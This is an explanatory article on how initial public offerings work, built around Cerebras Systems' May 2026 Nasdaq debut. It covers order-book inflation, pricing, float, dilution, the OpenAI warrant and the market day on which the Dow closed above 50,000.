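# Cerebras's May 2026 stock market debut as a test for the SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic listings

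## How a company goes public and what its first trading day measures

Cerebras Systems, based in Sunnyvale, California, makes computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 14 May 2026 and ended the day 68% above the offering price, which the first buyers had paid the evening before. Many commentators treated the debut as an early measure of public investors' appetite for the offerings that three far larger private companies were preparing: the rocket maker SpaceX and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX listed in June, and Anthropic followed in November with the largest offering on record. OpenAI postponed its listing to 2027, and Cerebras's shares later fell far below their offering price.

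An initial public offering (IPO) is the first sale of a company's shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange. Until then, founders, employees and private investors own the company and have few ways to sell their shares. In most large IPOs, the company sells new shares and keeps the proceeds. In some, existing shareholders also sell part of their stake and keep that money.

### From the draft filing to the roadshow

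A company must register an offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, or qualify for an exemption before it can offer shares to the American public. Many companies begin with a confidential filing, in which SEC staff review a draft of the registration document without publishing it. According to the law firm blog Cooley PubCo (2025), this lets a company keep sensitive information from competitors until it is almost ready to sell shares, and if it drops the plan, it may never have to publish the information. At first only smaller companies could file this way, but in 2017 SEC staff opened the procedure to companies of every size. When a newspaper reports a confidential filing, outsiders learn that an IPO may be coming but can't see the company's accounts.

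Under the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, a company that files confidentially must publish its registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts to market the shares. Most of the statement is the prospectus, which covers the company's business, risks, audited accounts and plans for the money. For a company that has never had to report to the public, the prospectus is often the first reliable look at its finances. SEC staff check the disclosure for gaps and contradictions. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that they do not judge whether the shares are worth buying. Companies add little to the prospectus in public, because "gun-jumping" rules restrict what they may say during the listing process. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said in May 2026 that he would welcome changes to those rules, according to Insurance Journal's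 *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

The company next publishes a price range, say $17 to $19 a share, which it can raise or lower as it learns more about investor demand. The final price is often outside the original range. According to *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026), a collection of statistics on US listings since 1980, 23% of IPOs were priced above their original range and 28% below.

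Once the company has a price range, its executives and bankers go on a roadshow, a series of meetings with potential investors. Most of these investors are institutions such as mutual funds, pension funds and hedge funds. They use the meetings to learn about the company, while the bankers gauge how much they would pay for its shares.

### Orders, the offer price and allocation

During the roadshow, the investment banks managing the sale, called underwriters, collect orders from investors. This is called book-building, after the "book" that records how many shares each investor wants and at what price. The orders are not binding, because US law forbids contracts of sale until the SEC has declared the registration effective. Some investors name a maximum price, while others place strike orders, which state a quantity but leave the price open. According to the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding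 Prohibited Conduct in Connection with IPO Allocations* (2005), underwriters also typically ask investors what they think the company is worth, what price they expect the shares to trade at in three to six months, and whether they plan to keep the shares or resell them immediately (known as flipping).

If orders exceed the shares on sale, the offering is oversubscribed and the banks have to ration them. Investors expect this, so they ask for more than they want. Suppose a company offers 10 million shares to ten funds that each want 1.5 million. Honest orders would total 15 million, or one and a half times the supply. But if each fund expects to receive only a fifth of its order, it will ask for 7.5 million, and orders will total 75 million. The company can then announce that orders came to seven and a half times the supply, although the funds still want only 15 million shares. An even split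 gives each fund 1 million shares, about 13% of its order instead of the 20% it expected, so it will ask for more next time.

The chance that everyone else will stay away restrains the funds, because a fund that asks for 7.5 million shares in an unpopular company might get them all.

*The Role of Retail Investors in Book Built IPOs* (Pollack, 2013), a student thesis on Indian offerings, noted that most investors acknowledge having to inflate their bids. India's rules encourage this by allocating many of the shares in strict proportion to orders, as *Hudco IPO*, an article in the trade publication GlobalCapital, described. American underwriters can treat an order that looks inflated as smaller than stated, but they have to guess by how much. GlobalCapital's *I like big books and I cannot lie* argued that the size of the order book is no guide to real demand in deals like the oil company Saudi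 Aramco's bond sale, which drew $85 billion of orders despite a European ban on inflating orders that dates from 2016.

On the evening before trading starts, the underwriters recommend an offer price, the single price at which the chosen investors will buy, and the company makes the final decision. The company wants a high price, within reason, to raise more money. The underwriters earn a percentage of the proceeds (2.35% in the case of Cerebras), so they also gain from a high price, but only slightly. They also have to sell every share, and the buyers are clients with whom they do other business all year, so they have some reason to leave the buyers a profit. *Quid Pro Quo* (Jenkinson, Jones and Suntheim, 2017), which uses records that the British regulator had obtained from the banks, reports that investor clients brought those banks an average of $37 billion a year in revenue of all kinds,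 while IPO fees came to about $437 million.

The underwriters also decide who gets the shares. Most go to institutions and wealthy clients, so small investors mostly have to wait until trading opens to buy. Jenkinson and colleagues studied 220 mostly European IPOs from 2010 to 2015. They found that the clients who generated the most revenue for a bank received about 60% more, relative to what they had asked for, than clients who generated none, though at two of the banks the effect was weak at best. Banks also favoured investors who had come to meetings, and they cut hedge funds' orders more heavily than those of funds that only buy and hold. Cornelli and Goldreich (2001) found in *Bookbuilding and Strategic Allocation* that regular customers did well, especially when an issue was heavily oversubscribed.

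### The first day of trading

The next day the exchange gathers buy and sell orders and opens trading at a price that matches them, which can be well above the offer price. From here on, investors trade with one another and the company receives nothing. Two standard measures compare the offer price with the price at the end of that day:

first-day return = (closing price − offer price) ÷ offer price

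money left on the table = shares sold × (closing price − offer price)

Suppose the invented company sold its 10 million shares at $20 and they closed at $30. The first-day return is $10 ÷ $20, or 50%. The company raised $200 million before fees. The shares it sold gained 10 million × $10, or $100 million, which is called the money left on the table. That gain went to the funds that received shares the evening before. Someone who bought at the opening for, say, $33 lost 9% by the close. The $100 million is only a rough measure of what the company gave up, because nobody knows whether investors would have bought all 10 million shares at $30.

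A newly listed stock normally rises somewhat on its first trading day. Across the 9,343 US IPOs from 1980 to 2025 in Ritter's main sample, the median first-day return was 7.0%, but a minority of very large gains pulled the average up to 19.0%. About one in six stocks closed below the offer price. In 1999, near the peak of the internet boom, the average return reached 71.2%.

Underwriters can also influence early trading. They usually hold an over-allotment option, which lets them buy extra shares from the company at the offer price, typically within 30 days. They sell these extra shares to investors at the start. If the price then falls, they can buy shares back in the market, which supports the price. If it rises, they buy the extra shares from the company instead. Cerebras (2026) reported that its underwriters exercised their option in full.

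### Why a large rise is hard to read

The invented company's 50% rise could have come from strong demand, perhaps because many investors who received no shares valued the company at $30, or because good news arrived overnight. The price could also have risen that far if the funds had been willing to pay $30 all along and the company had settled for $20. In that case the rise would reflect the negotiation more than a surge of enthusiasm.

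The float, meaning the shares that investors can freely trade, also affects the first-day price. Suppose the invented company has 100 million shares. Only the 10 million sold in the IPO can trade on the first day, because insiders and early investors have signed lock-up agreements, which typically bar them from selling for 180 days. Not all of those 10 million are for sale either, because underwriters discourage flipping, or quickly reselling IPO shares, and may refuse shares in later IPOs to clients who do it. If buyers together want 8 million shares, the price has to rise until enough funds that would rather keep their shares agree to sell. Had the company sold 40 million shares, the same buyers might have got what they wanted at $22.

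In practice, the causes overlap. A low offer price attracts more orders, which leaves more investors without shares, and some of them compete for a small float the next morning. How much each cause contributed cannot be determined from the percentage alone.

The share price becomes a slightly better guide to the company's value over time, because the float grows. When the example company's lock-up ends, as many as 90 million more shares can reach the market, nine times the original supply. If many holders sell at once, the price may fall sharply even if no one thinks worse of the business. To limit the drop, some companies release the shares in stages, as Cerebras did between its first trading day and November 2026.

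A small float also means that trades in a few shares set the value of all the others. At $30 a share, the invented company's 100 million outstanding shares are worth $3 billion, up from $2 billion at the offer price, although only a tenth of them could be traded. This market value excludes shares not yet issued. Employees hold options and stock awards that will turn into shares, and business partners may hold warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. If these would add 25 million shares, the fully diluted value is 125 million × $30, or $3.75 billion.

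Both figures are correct, and news reports often give one without saying which. They can differ widely for a young technology company. Cerebras's prospectus counted 215 million shares outstanding after the offering, excluding about 89 million that options, awards and warrants could add. Fully diluted value is somewhat too high, because option holders must pay for their shares and some awards depend on conditions the company may never meet.

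### Three meanings of "appetite"

People who call a debut a test of investors' appetite may mean orders at the offer price, buying on the first day, or willingness to hold the shares for months, and one of these can be strong while another is weak.

Orders at the offer price are the most directly relevant measure for the next company to go public, because that company will sell its own shares at an offer price, not at a first-day closing price. These orders come mainly from institutions, and the underwriters set the price partly to please them. The public usually learns only how many times orders exceeded the number of shares available, and investors inflate that figure by ordering more shares than they want.

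On the first trading day, everyone else can buy the shares at the market price. Their orders provide new information about demand, because the SEC forbids underwriters to solicit orders for the first days of trading while they are still distributing the IPO shares, or to reward promises of such orders with a bigger allocation. Some banks did this in the boom of the late 1990s, which made shares look scarcer than they were. But many first-day buyers sell quickly. Ritter's turnover tables in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026) cover US companies whose shares rose more than 60% on the first day. For those that listed from 2001 to 2025, trading volume on the busiest early day, almost always the first, averaged 118.6% of the number of shares sold in the IPO. Some shares must have changed hands at least twice, so part of the demand came from traders who sold again within hours.

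Investors' willingness to hold the stock takes months to observe. It shows in the share price as the company reports its first results and more shares come out of lock-up. Underwriters can ask funds in advance how long they plan to hold, but the answers aren't binding, and a fund that wants a larger allocation has an incentive to call itself a patient investor. Patient investors matter much more than quick ones to a company that wants to raise tens of billions of dollars, because every fund that sells early needs another buyer for its shares.

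## The companies waiting to list, and Cerebras's route to the front, up to early May 2026

In the spring of 2026, SpaceX was preparing to raise tens of billions of dollars in a stock market listing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were considering their own. Most of what the public knew about these plans came from anonymous sources speaking to reporters.

### SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI

SpaceX was furthest along. On 1 April, Bloomberg's *SpaceX Said to File Confidentially for IPO Before AI Rivals* (2026) reported that the company had sent the SEC a confidential draft IPO filing and was on track to list in June, ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 to build reusable rockets. In February 2026 it merged with xAI, his AI company, in a deal that valued the combined business at $1.25 trillion. According to Satellite Markets' *SpaceX Files Confidential IPO* (2026), SpaceX now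 wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion and hoped to raise up to $75 billion, more than three times the largest US IPO until then. At that valuation, $75 billion would buy only about 4% of the company.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, was considering a listing as soon as October. Bloomberg's *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026) reported on 27 March that the company had held early discussions with banks and was trying to list before OpenAI. Anthropic was also considering another private funding round before listing. The Next Web's *Anthropic is considering a funding round* put the round at about $50 billion, at a valuation of around $900 billion, with a board decision due in May.

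That valuation would take Anthropic past OpenAI, which investors had last valued at $852 billion. OpenAI's plans were less definite. Bloomberg expected it to list after SpaceX, and named Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley as likely candidates for leading roles in both its offering and Anthropic's. Morgan Stanley was also the first bank named on the cover of Cerebras's prospectus. The bank might soon ask the funds that bought Cerebras shares for much larger orders, so it had an extra reason to leave them a profit.

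At these prices the three companies were together worth about $3.5 trillion, but none of them had yet asked the wider market to pay such prices. Private companies negotiate their valuations with a small number of investors, and SpaceX's $1.75 trillion was only a target.

### Why investors wanted a first test

Only a handful of technology companies had gone public between 2021 and early 2025, because higher interest rates had made unprofitable companies less attractive, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*.

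The best-known AI listing in that period was that of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power from data centers full of Nvidia's AI chips. In March 2025 it sold its shares at $40, below its published range of $47 to $55, and raised $1.5 billion. The shares closed at $40 on the first day and fell 7% on the second. By late June they were trading above $180.

CoreWeave's listing had also been a test of how the market judged AI companies, and its first two days were misleading. Orders at the offer price were weak, and so was first-day buying, yet within three months investors were paying more than four times that price. This left bankers without a clear precedent for pricing the next AI offering.

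Then, in early 2026, the war with Iran pushed share prices down and some companies postponed their listings. This added a more basic doubt about whether investors would buy into large new offerings of any kind. Cerebras was ready to list before June, and its debut could help answer both questions.

### The first attempt and the G42 review

Cerebras had been trying to list for almost two years. It submitted a confidential draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024) on 17 June 2024 and filed publicly that September. Renaissance Capital, a firm that tracks IPOs, estimated the offering would raise $800 million.

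The difficulty was G42, an AI and cloud computing company based in Abu Dhabi. G42 supplied 87% of Cerebras's revenue in the first half of 2024 and had agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), led by the Treasury Department, reviews such purchases for national security risks. G42 once had close ties to the Chinese technology company Huawei, but it had already cut them and signed a security agreement with the US government to win approval for a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft.

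Cerebras and G42 notified the committee of the share purchase themselves. They later changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, argued that the committee had no authority over such shares, and asked to withdraw the notice. The committee was still considering that request six months later. CP24's *Cerebras IPO further delayed as U.S. national security review drags on* (2025) reported that executives had hoped the new Trump administration would approve the deal quickly. But the Treasury post that oversees the committee was vacant, and lawyers said career staff were reluctant to approve such a sensitive case without political backing. Cerebras could have gone ahead with the IPO, but buyers would not have known whether its main customer could also become a large shareholder.

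The committee cleared the investment soon afterwards. Cerebras announced the news on 31 March 2025, the same Monday on which CoreWeave's shares fell 7%.

Cerebras still did not list. It left its prospectus unchanged for another six months, and at the end of September it announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion. Three days later it withdrew the filing, as Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) reported. Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, considered the 2024 prospectus out of date and said that the company still wanted to go public, according to Newsio's *AI chipmaker Cerebras withdraws IPO* (2025). The new money may also have made the IPO less urgent, but SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025) called the connection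 between the funding and the withdrawal unclear.

The $8.1 billion valuation is also a reason to be cautious about figures from anonymous sources. In March 2025 one of CP24's sources had said that Cerebras's value had nearly doubled from about $8 billion, but when investors put in money six months later, they valued the company at almost the original figure.

### The second attempt

In March 2026, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Cerebras had filed confidentially again, this time for an offering of about $2 billion. The company filed publicly on 17 April. On 4 May, two days after the 15-day minimum had passed, it published the terms of the offering, 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each.

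At the middle of that range, the offering would raise $3.4 billion, about four times the estimate for the first attempt. The 213 million shares outstanding afterwards would be worth $25.6 billion, more than three times Cerebras's valuation the previous September. Cerebras was still much smaller than the companies waiting to list after it. SpaceX, for example, hoped to raise about 22 times as much.

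### A chip made from a whole wafer

Chip factories normally print many chips on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, and then cut them apart, but Cerebras keeps the silicon in one piece. Its current processor is about the size of a dinner plate and, according to Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), 58 times larger than Nvidia's B200 chip.

The chip is so large because running AI models requires moving huge amounts of data between processors and memory. Data travels much faster within a chip than between chips, and moving it takes less power. Many small chips need cables and switches to connect them, while Cerebras can put 900,000 processing cores and 44 gigabytes of fast memory on one piece of silicon.

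Earlier attempts to sell chips the size of a whole wafer had failed, partly because wafers have flaws. A factory can throw away a small flawed chip and sell the rest, but a chip that takes up the whole wafer will almost certainly contain flaws. Cerebras builds spare parts into its chip, which shuts down faulty areas and sends data around them.

Cerebras says its machines run leading open-source models up to 15 times faster than systems built on graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells. Speed matters most for inference, the work a trained model does each time someone uses it. For example, a programmer waiting for an AI system to write and test code will notice the difference.

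Cerebras delivered its first systems in 2020, when few customers wanted them. Hornstein, Roof and Weinberg wrote in *Cerebras IPO Winners Include Foundation, Benchmark—and OpenAI* that investors could at times have been forgiven for losing hope. Revenue was only $24.6 million in 2022, then rose to $290.3 million in 2024 and $510.0 million in 2025. About 70% of the 2025 total came from selling machines, and the rest from cloud computing and other services.

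### A profit that came from a one-off gain

According to news reports of the April filing, Cerebras made a profit in 2025. Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) reported net income of $87.9 million, compared with a loss of $484.8 million the year before. Both the profit and the size of the turnaround are misleading.

The $87.9 million is the part of the profit that accounting rules assign to holders of common shares. Cerebras's total net income was $237.8 million, and the rest went on paper to the preferred shares that private investors held before the IPO. Net income included a one-off gain of $363.3 million, without which Cerebras would have lost about $125 million.

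The gain came from the end of a forward contract, an agreement to sell something later on terms fixed in advance. Burke (2026), in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown*, connects it with G42. If a company has promised to sell shares at a fixed price and their value rises, it must record a loss because the promise would cost more to keep, even though it has paid nothing. When the contract ends, the company removes the liability and records a gain. Cerebras had booked a $401.3 million loss on the contract in 2024, so most of the apparent recovery in 2025 came from reversing that loss.

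Cerebras's operating loss, which leaves out the contract, grew from $101.4 million to $145.9 million as spending on research and sales rose faster than gross profit. A growing loss is not unusual for a company expanding by 76% a year, but investors were buying that growth, and the reported profit was a poor measure of it.

### A few very large customers

Cerebras had grown but was still almost as dependent on Abu Dhabi. G42's share of revenue fell from 85% in 2024 to 24% in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, made up 62%. Accounting rules treat the university and G42 as related parties. Together they provided 86% of revenue, leaving about $71 million from all other customers.

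Unlike the old prospectus, the new one included a contract with OpenAI. Cerebras also had a preliminary, partly binding agreement with Amazon's cloud division to install Cerebras machines in Amazon's data centers. These deals were likely to reduce the company's reliance on the Emirates, but the OpenAI contract was so large that it made Cerebras dependent on OpenAI.

### The tie to OpenAI

OpenAI signed the contract in December 2025, agreeing to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. (The industry measures data centers by the electricity they use.) Cerebras expected to deliver the capacity between 2026 and 2028, and valued the deal at more than $20 billion, about 40 times its 2025 revenue. OpenAI can also buy another 1,250 megawatts by the end of 2030.

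OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to help build the machines and data centers. It will waive the interest on any amount Cerebras repays in computing capacity or equipment instead of cash.

It also received a warrant for 33,445,026 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, so that the full set would cost it about $334. At $120 a share they would be worth $4 billion. OpenAI has to earn the right to buy them in stages:

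| Shares | Condition |
|---|---|
| 4,459,337 | Cerebras receives the $1 billion loan (met in January 2026) |
| 5,574,171 | Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, based on a 30-day average share price, or OpenAI makes certain payments, whichever comes first |
| 23,411,518 | Cerebras delivers computing capacity, in several stages |

So 70% of the warrant depends on how much capacity OpenAI buys, and OpenAI gets all of that portion only if it takes the full 2,000 megawatts. The second condition, though, gave OpenAI a direct interest in the share price. With 213 million shares outstanding, a market value of $40 billion equals about $188 a share, well above the range Cerebras published in May.

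The warrant works much like a discount, because OpenAI receives nearly free shares in return for paying for computing. Accounting rules also treat it that way, so from the first quarter of 2026 Cerebras had to subtract part of the value of its customers' warrants from its revenue. It warned that this would slow its reported growth.

OpenAI can cancel some or all of the contract if Cerebras delivers capacity late or its service fails too often, and Cerebras may then have to repay the loan immediately. The contract also stops Cerebras from selling certain products to some of OpenAI's competitors, which makes it harder to replace OpenAI with other large customers.

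Anyone who bought Cerebras shares was therefore betting partly on OpenAI. Cerebras's revenue would have to grow many times over to justify a value of $25.6 billion, and much of that growth was supposed to come from OpenAI, which would itself need to raise a great deal of money. If investors turned against OpenAI's offering, Cerebras's largest contract would look less secure.

The reverse does not follow so easily. Cerebras gets paid when OpenAI spends heavily on computing, whether or not that spending ever earns OpenAI's shareholders a profit. An investor who expected years of such spending could buy Cerebras while thinking $852 billion was far too much to pay for OpenAI.

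## The Cerebras offering and the record market of 14 May 2026

Cerebras began its roadshow and published its first price range on 4 May 2026. Selling all 28 million shares at the top of that range, $125 each, would raise $3.5 billion and value the outstanding shares at $26.6 billion, according to Quartz's *AI chipmaker Cerebras is kicking off its IPO roadshow* (2026). Cerebras (2026) announced the same day that the underwriters would also have an option to buy another 4.2 million shares.

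The Next Web's *Cerebras files updated IPO terms* reported that days earlier the company had been preparing to seek up to $4 billion at a valuation of roughly $40 billion, and that the published range was closer to what private investors had paid in February. But Cerebras may have lowered its target valuation by less than these figures suggest. If the $40 billion included the shares that options, stock awards and warrants could create, the comparable figure at $125 a share was about $38 billion.

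A company that expects strong demand also benefits from a low starting range, because each public increase shows investors that others want the shares. CoreWeave had signaled weak demand a year earlier when it sold its shares below its range.

### From $125 to $185 in nine days

On Friday 8 May, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Cerebras would probably raise its price range to between $125 and $135 a share the following Monday. By Sunday, Reuters had reported a higher range of $150 to $160 and an increase to 30 million shares, according to Bloomberg's *Cerebras to Boost Price of IPO to as High as $160* (2026). Cerebras raised the range on Monday and set the offer price at $185 on Wednesday evening, 13 May.

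| Date | Shares on sale | Price per share | Amount raised | Value of outstanding shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May | 28 million | $115–$125 | $3.2–3.5 billion | $24.5–26.6 billion |
| 11 May | 30 million | $150–$160 | $4.5–4.8 billion | $32.3–34.4 billion |
| 13 May | 30 million | $185 | $5.55 billion | $39.8 billion |

The offer price was 54% above the middle of the first range and 16% above the top of the second. Almost a quarter of American IPOs price above their original range, but Cerebras did so after already raising the range by 29%.

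Cerebras raised $2.05 billion more than it would have at the top of the first price range. Only $250 million of that came from the 2 million added shares (valued at $125 each), and the rest came from the higher price. The company could have met some of the demand by selling many more shares, but it chose to charge more for almost the same number, which kept the float small.

At $185 a share, Cerebras's outstanding shares were worth just under the $40 billion valuation that had circulated before the roadshow. OpenAI could earn another 5.6 million shares under its warrant at a market value of $40 billion, but that condition depends on a 30-day average price.

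### Orders for 20 times the shares

The same unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg on 8 May said orders came to more than 20 times the number of shares available, which is the best-known figure for demand (Bloomberg, *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Is Said to Plan Raising IPO Price Range*, 2026).

Investors ordered 560 million shares, more than two and a half times the number the company would have outstanding. At the prices then on offer, those orders were worth between $64 billion and $70 billion. But funds had probably asked for more shares than they wanted. If the average fund asked for ten times what it wanted, real demand was about twice the supply, which would still make the offering successful but much less remarkable.

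Reuters reported that before the formal launch, investors had indicated interest in more than $10 billion of shares, about three times the $3.5 billion that Cerebras first set out to raise. Orders could have grown from three to 20 times the supply within days because the roadshow reached new investors, or because funds inflated their orders further once they heard that the offering was popular.

After the pricing, Quartz (2026) again reported orders for more than 20 times the number of shares on offer. At the final price of $185, 20 times the supply would have cost $111 billion. Many investors who had set a maximum price presumably dropped out or cut back as the price rose from $125, so reporters may have been repeating an old figure.

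The offer price is better evidence. Funds that thought $185 a share was too much could still have withdrawn their orders on Wednesday evening. Enough funds kept their orders for Cerebras to sell $5.55 billion of shares in what was then the year's largest IPO.

### The first day

The shares opened at $350 on Thursday 14 May, 89% above the offer price. They climbed to $386.34, more than double the offer price, according to Converge Digest. The exchange halted trading at one point because the price was moving so quickly. The shares closed at $311.07, a first-day return of 68.1% (rounded up to 68.2% in some reports).

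Several accounts misstate these prices. Nolan and Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the shares had risen more than 100% when trading opened, but that would have required an opening price above $370. An opening price of $385, which is close to the day's high, and a closing price of $331 have also circulated, and both are wrong.

How well a buyer did depended on when they bought:

| Bought at | Price | Gain or loss by the close |
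|---|---|---|
| Offer price, the evening before | $185.00 | +68.1% |
| Opening | $350.00 | −11.1% |
| Day's high | $386.34 | −19.5% |

Only investors chosen by the underwriters or the company could buy at $185. An ordinary investor who bought at the opening price of $350 was down $39 a share by the close, although headlines reported a 68% gain. First-day buyers were willing to pay far more than the institutions had, but by the afternoon there weren't enough of them to keep the price at $350.

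### Money left on the table

The gap between the offer price and the close was $126.07 a share:

30,000,000 × ($311.07 − $185.00) = $3.78 billion

That is more than seven times Cerebras's 2025 revenue. The underwriters exercised their option to buy 4.5 million extra shares, which brought the total raised to $6.38 billion. Including those shares, the money left on the table was $4.35 billion.

The banks stood to gain little from a higher price. They earned about $150 million in fees on the 34.5 million shares. If Cerebras had charged one dollar more per share, the banks' investor clients would have paid another $34.5 million, of which the company would have received $33.7 million and the banks together $811,000.

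Some of the gain may have gone to people close to the company. According to its final prospectus, Cerebras reserved up to 1.5 million shares at the offer price for long-serving employees and others whom management picked, possibly including business contacts, friends and family. If these buyers took all the reserved shares, their combined paper gain was $189 million by the close.

Selling shares below $311.07 left the existing owners with a smaller stake. At that price, Cerebras could have raised the same $5.55 billion by selling 17.8 million shares instead of 30 million. The other 12.2 million shares amount to almost 6% of the company.

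This probably overstates how much more Cerebras could have raised, because investors might not have bought all 30 million shares at $311. A price of $250 looks more realistic, since the shares closed 24% above that. It would have raised almost $2 billion more. But on Wednesday evening the banks could judge demand only from an inflated order book.

### Why one company was worth both $67 billion and $95 billion

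Bloomberg gave Cerebras a market value of $67 billion after the first day in *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026), while GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* put it at about $95 billion. Both used the same closing price. Bloomberg's figure matches the 215.1 million shares that would exist after the offering, and GamesBeat's matches a count that adds the shares Cerebras might still have to issue. The final prospectus lists these:

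| Shares | Millions | Value at $311.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Outstanding after the offering | 215.1 | $66.9 billion |
| Employee and other stock options | 28.4 | $8.8 billion |
| Stock awards that depend on continued service | 15.7 | $4.9 billion |
| Founders' awards that depend on market targets | 9.0 | $2.8 billion |
| OpenAI's warrant | 33.4 | $10.4 billion |
| Another warrant, at $100 a share | 2.7 | $0.8 billion |
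| Fully diluted total | 304.3 | $94.7 billion |

Two other published valuations also work out to about 305 million shares. Converge Digest valued the company at $56.4 billion at the offer price, and AskFuzz, a news site, cited a Reuters figure of $106.75 billion, which appears to use the opening price of $350.

The fully diluted figure is too high, mainly because it counts shares that may never be issued. The founders may never meet the targets for theirs, and OpenAI earns 23.4 million of its shares only as Cerebras delivers computing capacity. Excluding these shares lowers the value to about $85 billion. The money option holders must pay for their shares makes less difference, because their average price is only $4.97 and the company would collect just $0.4 billion even with the $100 warrant.

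The share price rose about 2.5-fold, from $125 at launch to $311 at the close. Comparing the $26.6 billion valuation at launch with the $95 billion valuation at the close overstates the rise, at about 3.5-fold, because the two valuations use different share counts.

By either count the shares were expensive. Briefing.com's *AI momentum pushes stocks to more record highs* (2026) called the valuation "nose-bleed" and put it at close to 140 times annual sales, using a market value of about $70 billion. Based on 2025 revenue of $510 million, the $67 billion valuation was 131 times sales and the $95 billion valuation was 186 times. Even at the offer price, the outstanding shares were valued at 78 times sales.

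### A float of about one share in six

At most 17% of Cerebras's shares could trade on the first day, or 37 million out of 219.6 million outstanding (the earlier total plus the underwriters' extra shares). Investors had bought 34.5 million, including the extra shares, and the lock-up agreements let employees below executive level sell up to 2.5 million more from the first morning. Fewer were available in practice, because many funds had bought their shares to keep.

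Trading in shares worth at most $11.5 billion therefore set a price for the entire company. Even if investors really wanted only a tenth of the shares they had ordered during the roadshow, they still wanted 56 million, more than the whole float. They would have wanted fewer at $311 than at $125, but the price had to rise a long way before demand fell to match supply.

Under the lock-up terms, employees could sell up to 2.5 million more shares the next morning if the first day's close exceeded 133% of the offer price, or $246.05. The close was well above that. Most other holders had to wait for later releases, which the prospectus spread out until November.

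### A record day, though not for the Dow

US share prices also rose on 14 May. The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, gained 0.8% to 7,501.24. It was the index's second record in two days and its first close above 7,500. The Nasdaq composite, which covers most companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, rose 0.9% to a record 26,635.22.

The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which tracks 30 large companies, gained 370.26 points, or 0.7%, and closed at 50,063.46. It had first crossed 50,000 on 6 February, when it jumped by 1,200 points (Choe, *Dow soars by 1,200 points to top 50,000 for the first time*, 2026). The Motley Fool's *Dow Jones Hits 50,000 For the First Time* (2026) wrongly reported at midday on 14 May that the index had never crossed that level before.

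In March, during the war with Iran, the Dow closed 10% below its peak. On 14 May it closed above 50,000 for the first time since February, but was almost 1% below its intraday high of 10 February. It passed that high on 22 May, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Dow hits first intraday record high since February* (2026).

Networking equipment maker Cisco was the main news of the day. Its latest quarterly profit and revenue beat analysts' expectations, and its forecast for the current quarter beat them easily, partly because of demand from companies building AI data centers. Its shares rose 13.4%, their biggest one-day gain in nearly 15 years, according to AP's *Cisco leads Wall Street to more records* (2026).

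Nvidia gained 4.4%. Reuters reported that the US government had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, and the bank UBS raised its price target for the shares from $245 to $275. Outside AI, the ticket seller StubHub, the cruise operator Viking and the insulated bottle seller Yeti rose after reporting better profits than analysts expected.

The economic news was less helpful. AP and Briefing.com disagreed about whether April's retail sales had missed or beaten forecasts, probably because they used different surveys of economists. New claims for unemployment benefits rose slightly but remained low. Oil barely moved that day, at about $106 a barrel, up from roughly $70 before the war. Some investors hoped that President Trump, who was meeting Xi Jinping in Beijing, would persuade China to press Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, but the meeting had produced little by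 the time trading ended.

Only six of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose on the record day. Technology gained 1.9%, while real estate and materials companies fell.

### How Cisco carried the Dow past 50,000

Cerebras had no direct part in the Dow's rise, because it was not one of the 30 companies in the index.

Most large indexes weight each company by its market value, but the Dow weights each by its share price, regardless of how many shares exist. Verizon, for example, made up only half a percent of the Dow in June because its share price was low, according to S&P Global's *Alphabet Set to Join and Honeywell International to Remain in Dow Jones* (2026), which announced Verizon's removal from the index.

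To calculate the index, its operator adds up the 30 share prices and divides the sum by a number called the divisor, which it adjusts when a company splits its shares or leaves the index. Surf Wiki's *Dow Jones Industrial Average* gives the divisor from before the June change as 0.16242563904928. Dividing 1 by that number shows that a $1 change in any member's share price moved the Dow by about 6.157 points. Cisco's shares rose by $13.66 and Nvidia's by $9.92, so:

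Cisco: 13.66 × 6.157 = 84 points

Nvidia: 9.92 × 6.157 = 61 points

Together they supplied 145 of the 370 points, or 39%, and the other 28 companies supplied a net 225. Briefing.com said the Dow's gain was "largely due" to Cisco, but Cisco accounted for less than a quarter of it. The Motley Fool said Cisco hadn't moved the indexes much. Without Cisco's 84 points, the Dow would have closed at 49,979, just below the 50,000 level that made headlines.

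The Dow is weighted by share price, so a small percentage move in an expensive stock can count for almost as much as a large one in a cheaper stock. In the early afternoon, Cisco was up 12% and Boeing was down 4%, according to Briefing.com's *Dow climbs 300 points as Cisco surges 12%* (2026). Boeing's shares cost about twice as much as Cisco's, so its fall took 57 points off the Dow, while Cisco's rise added 76.

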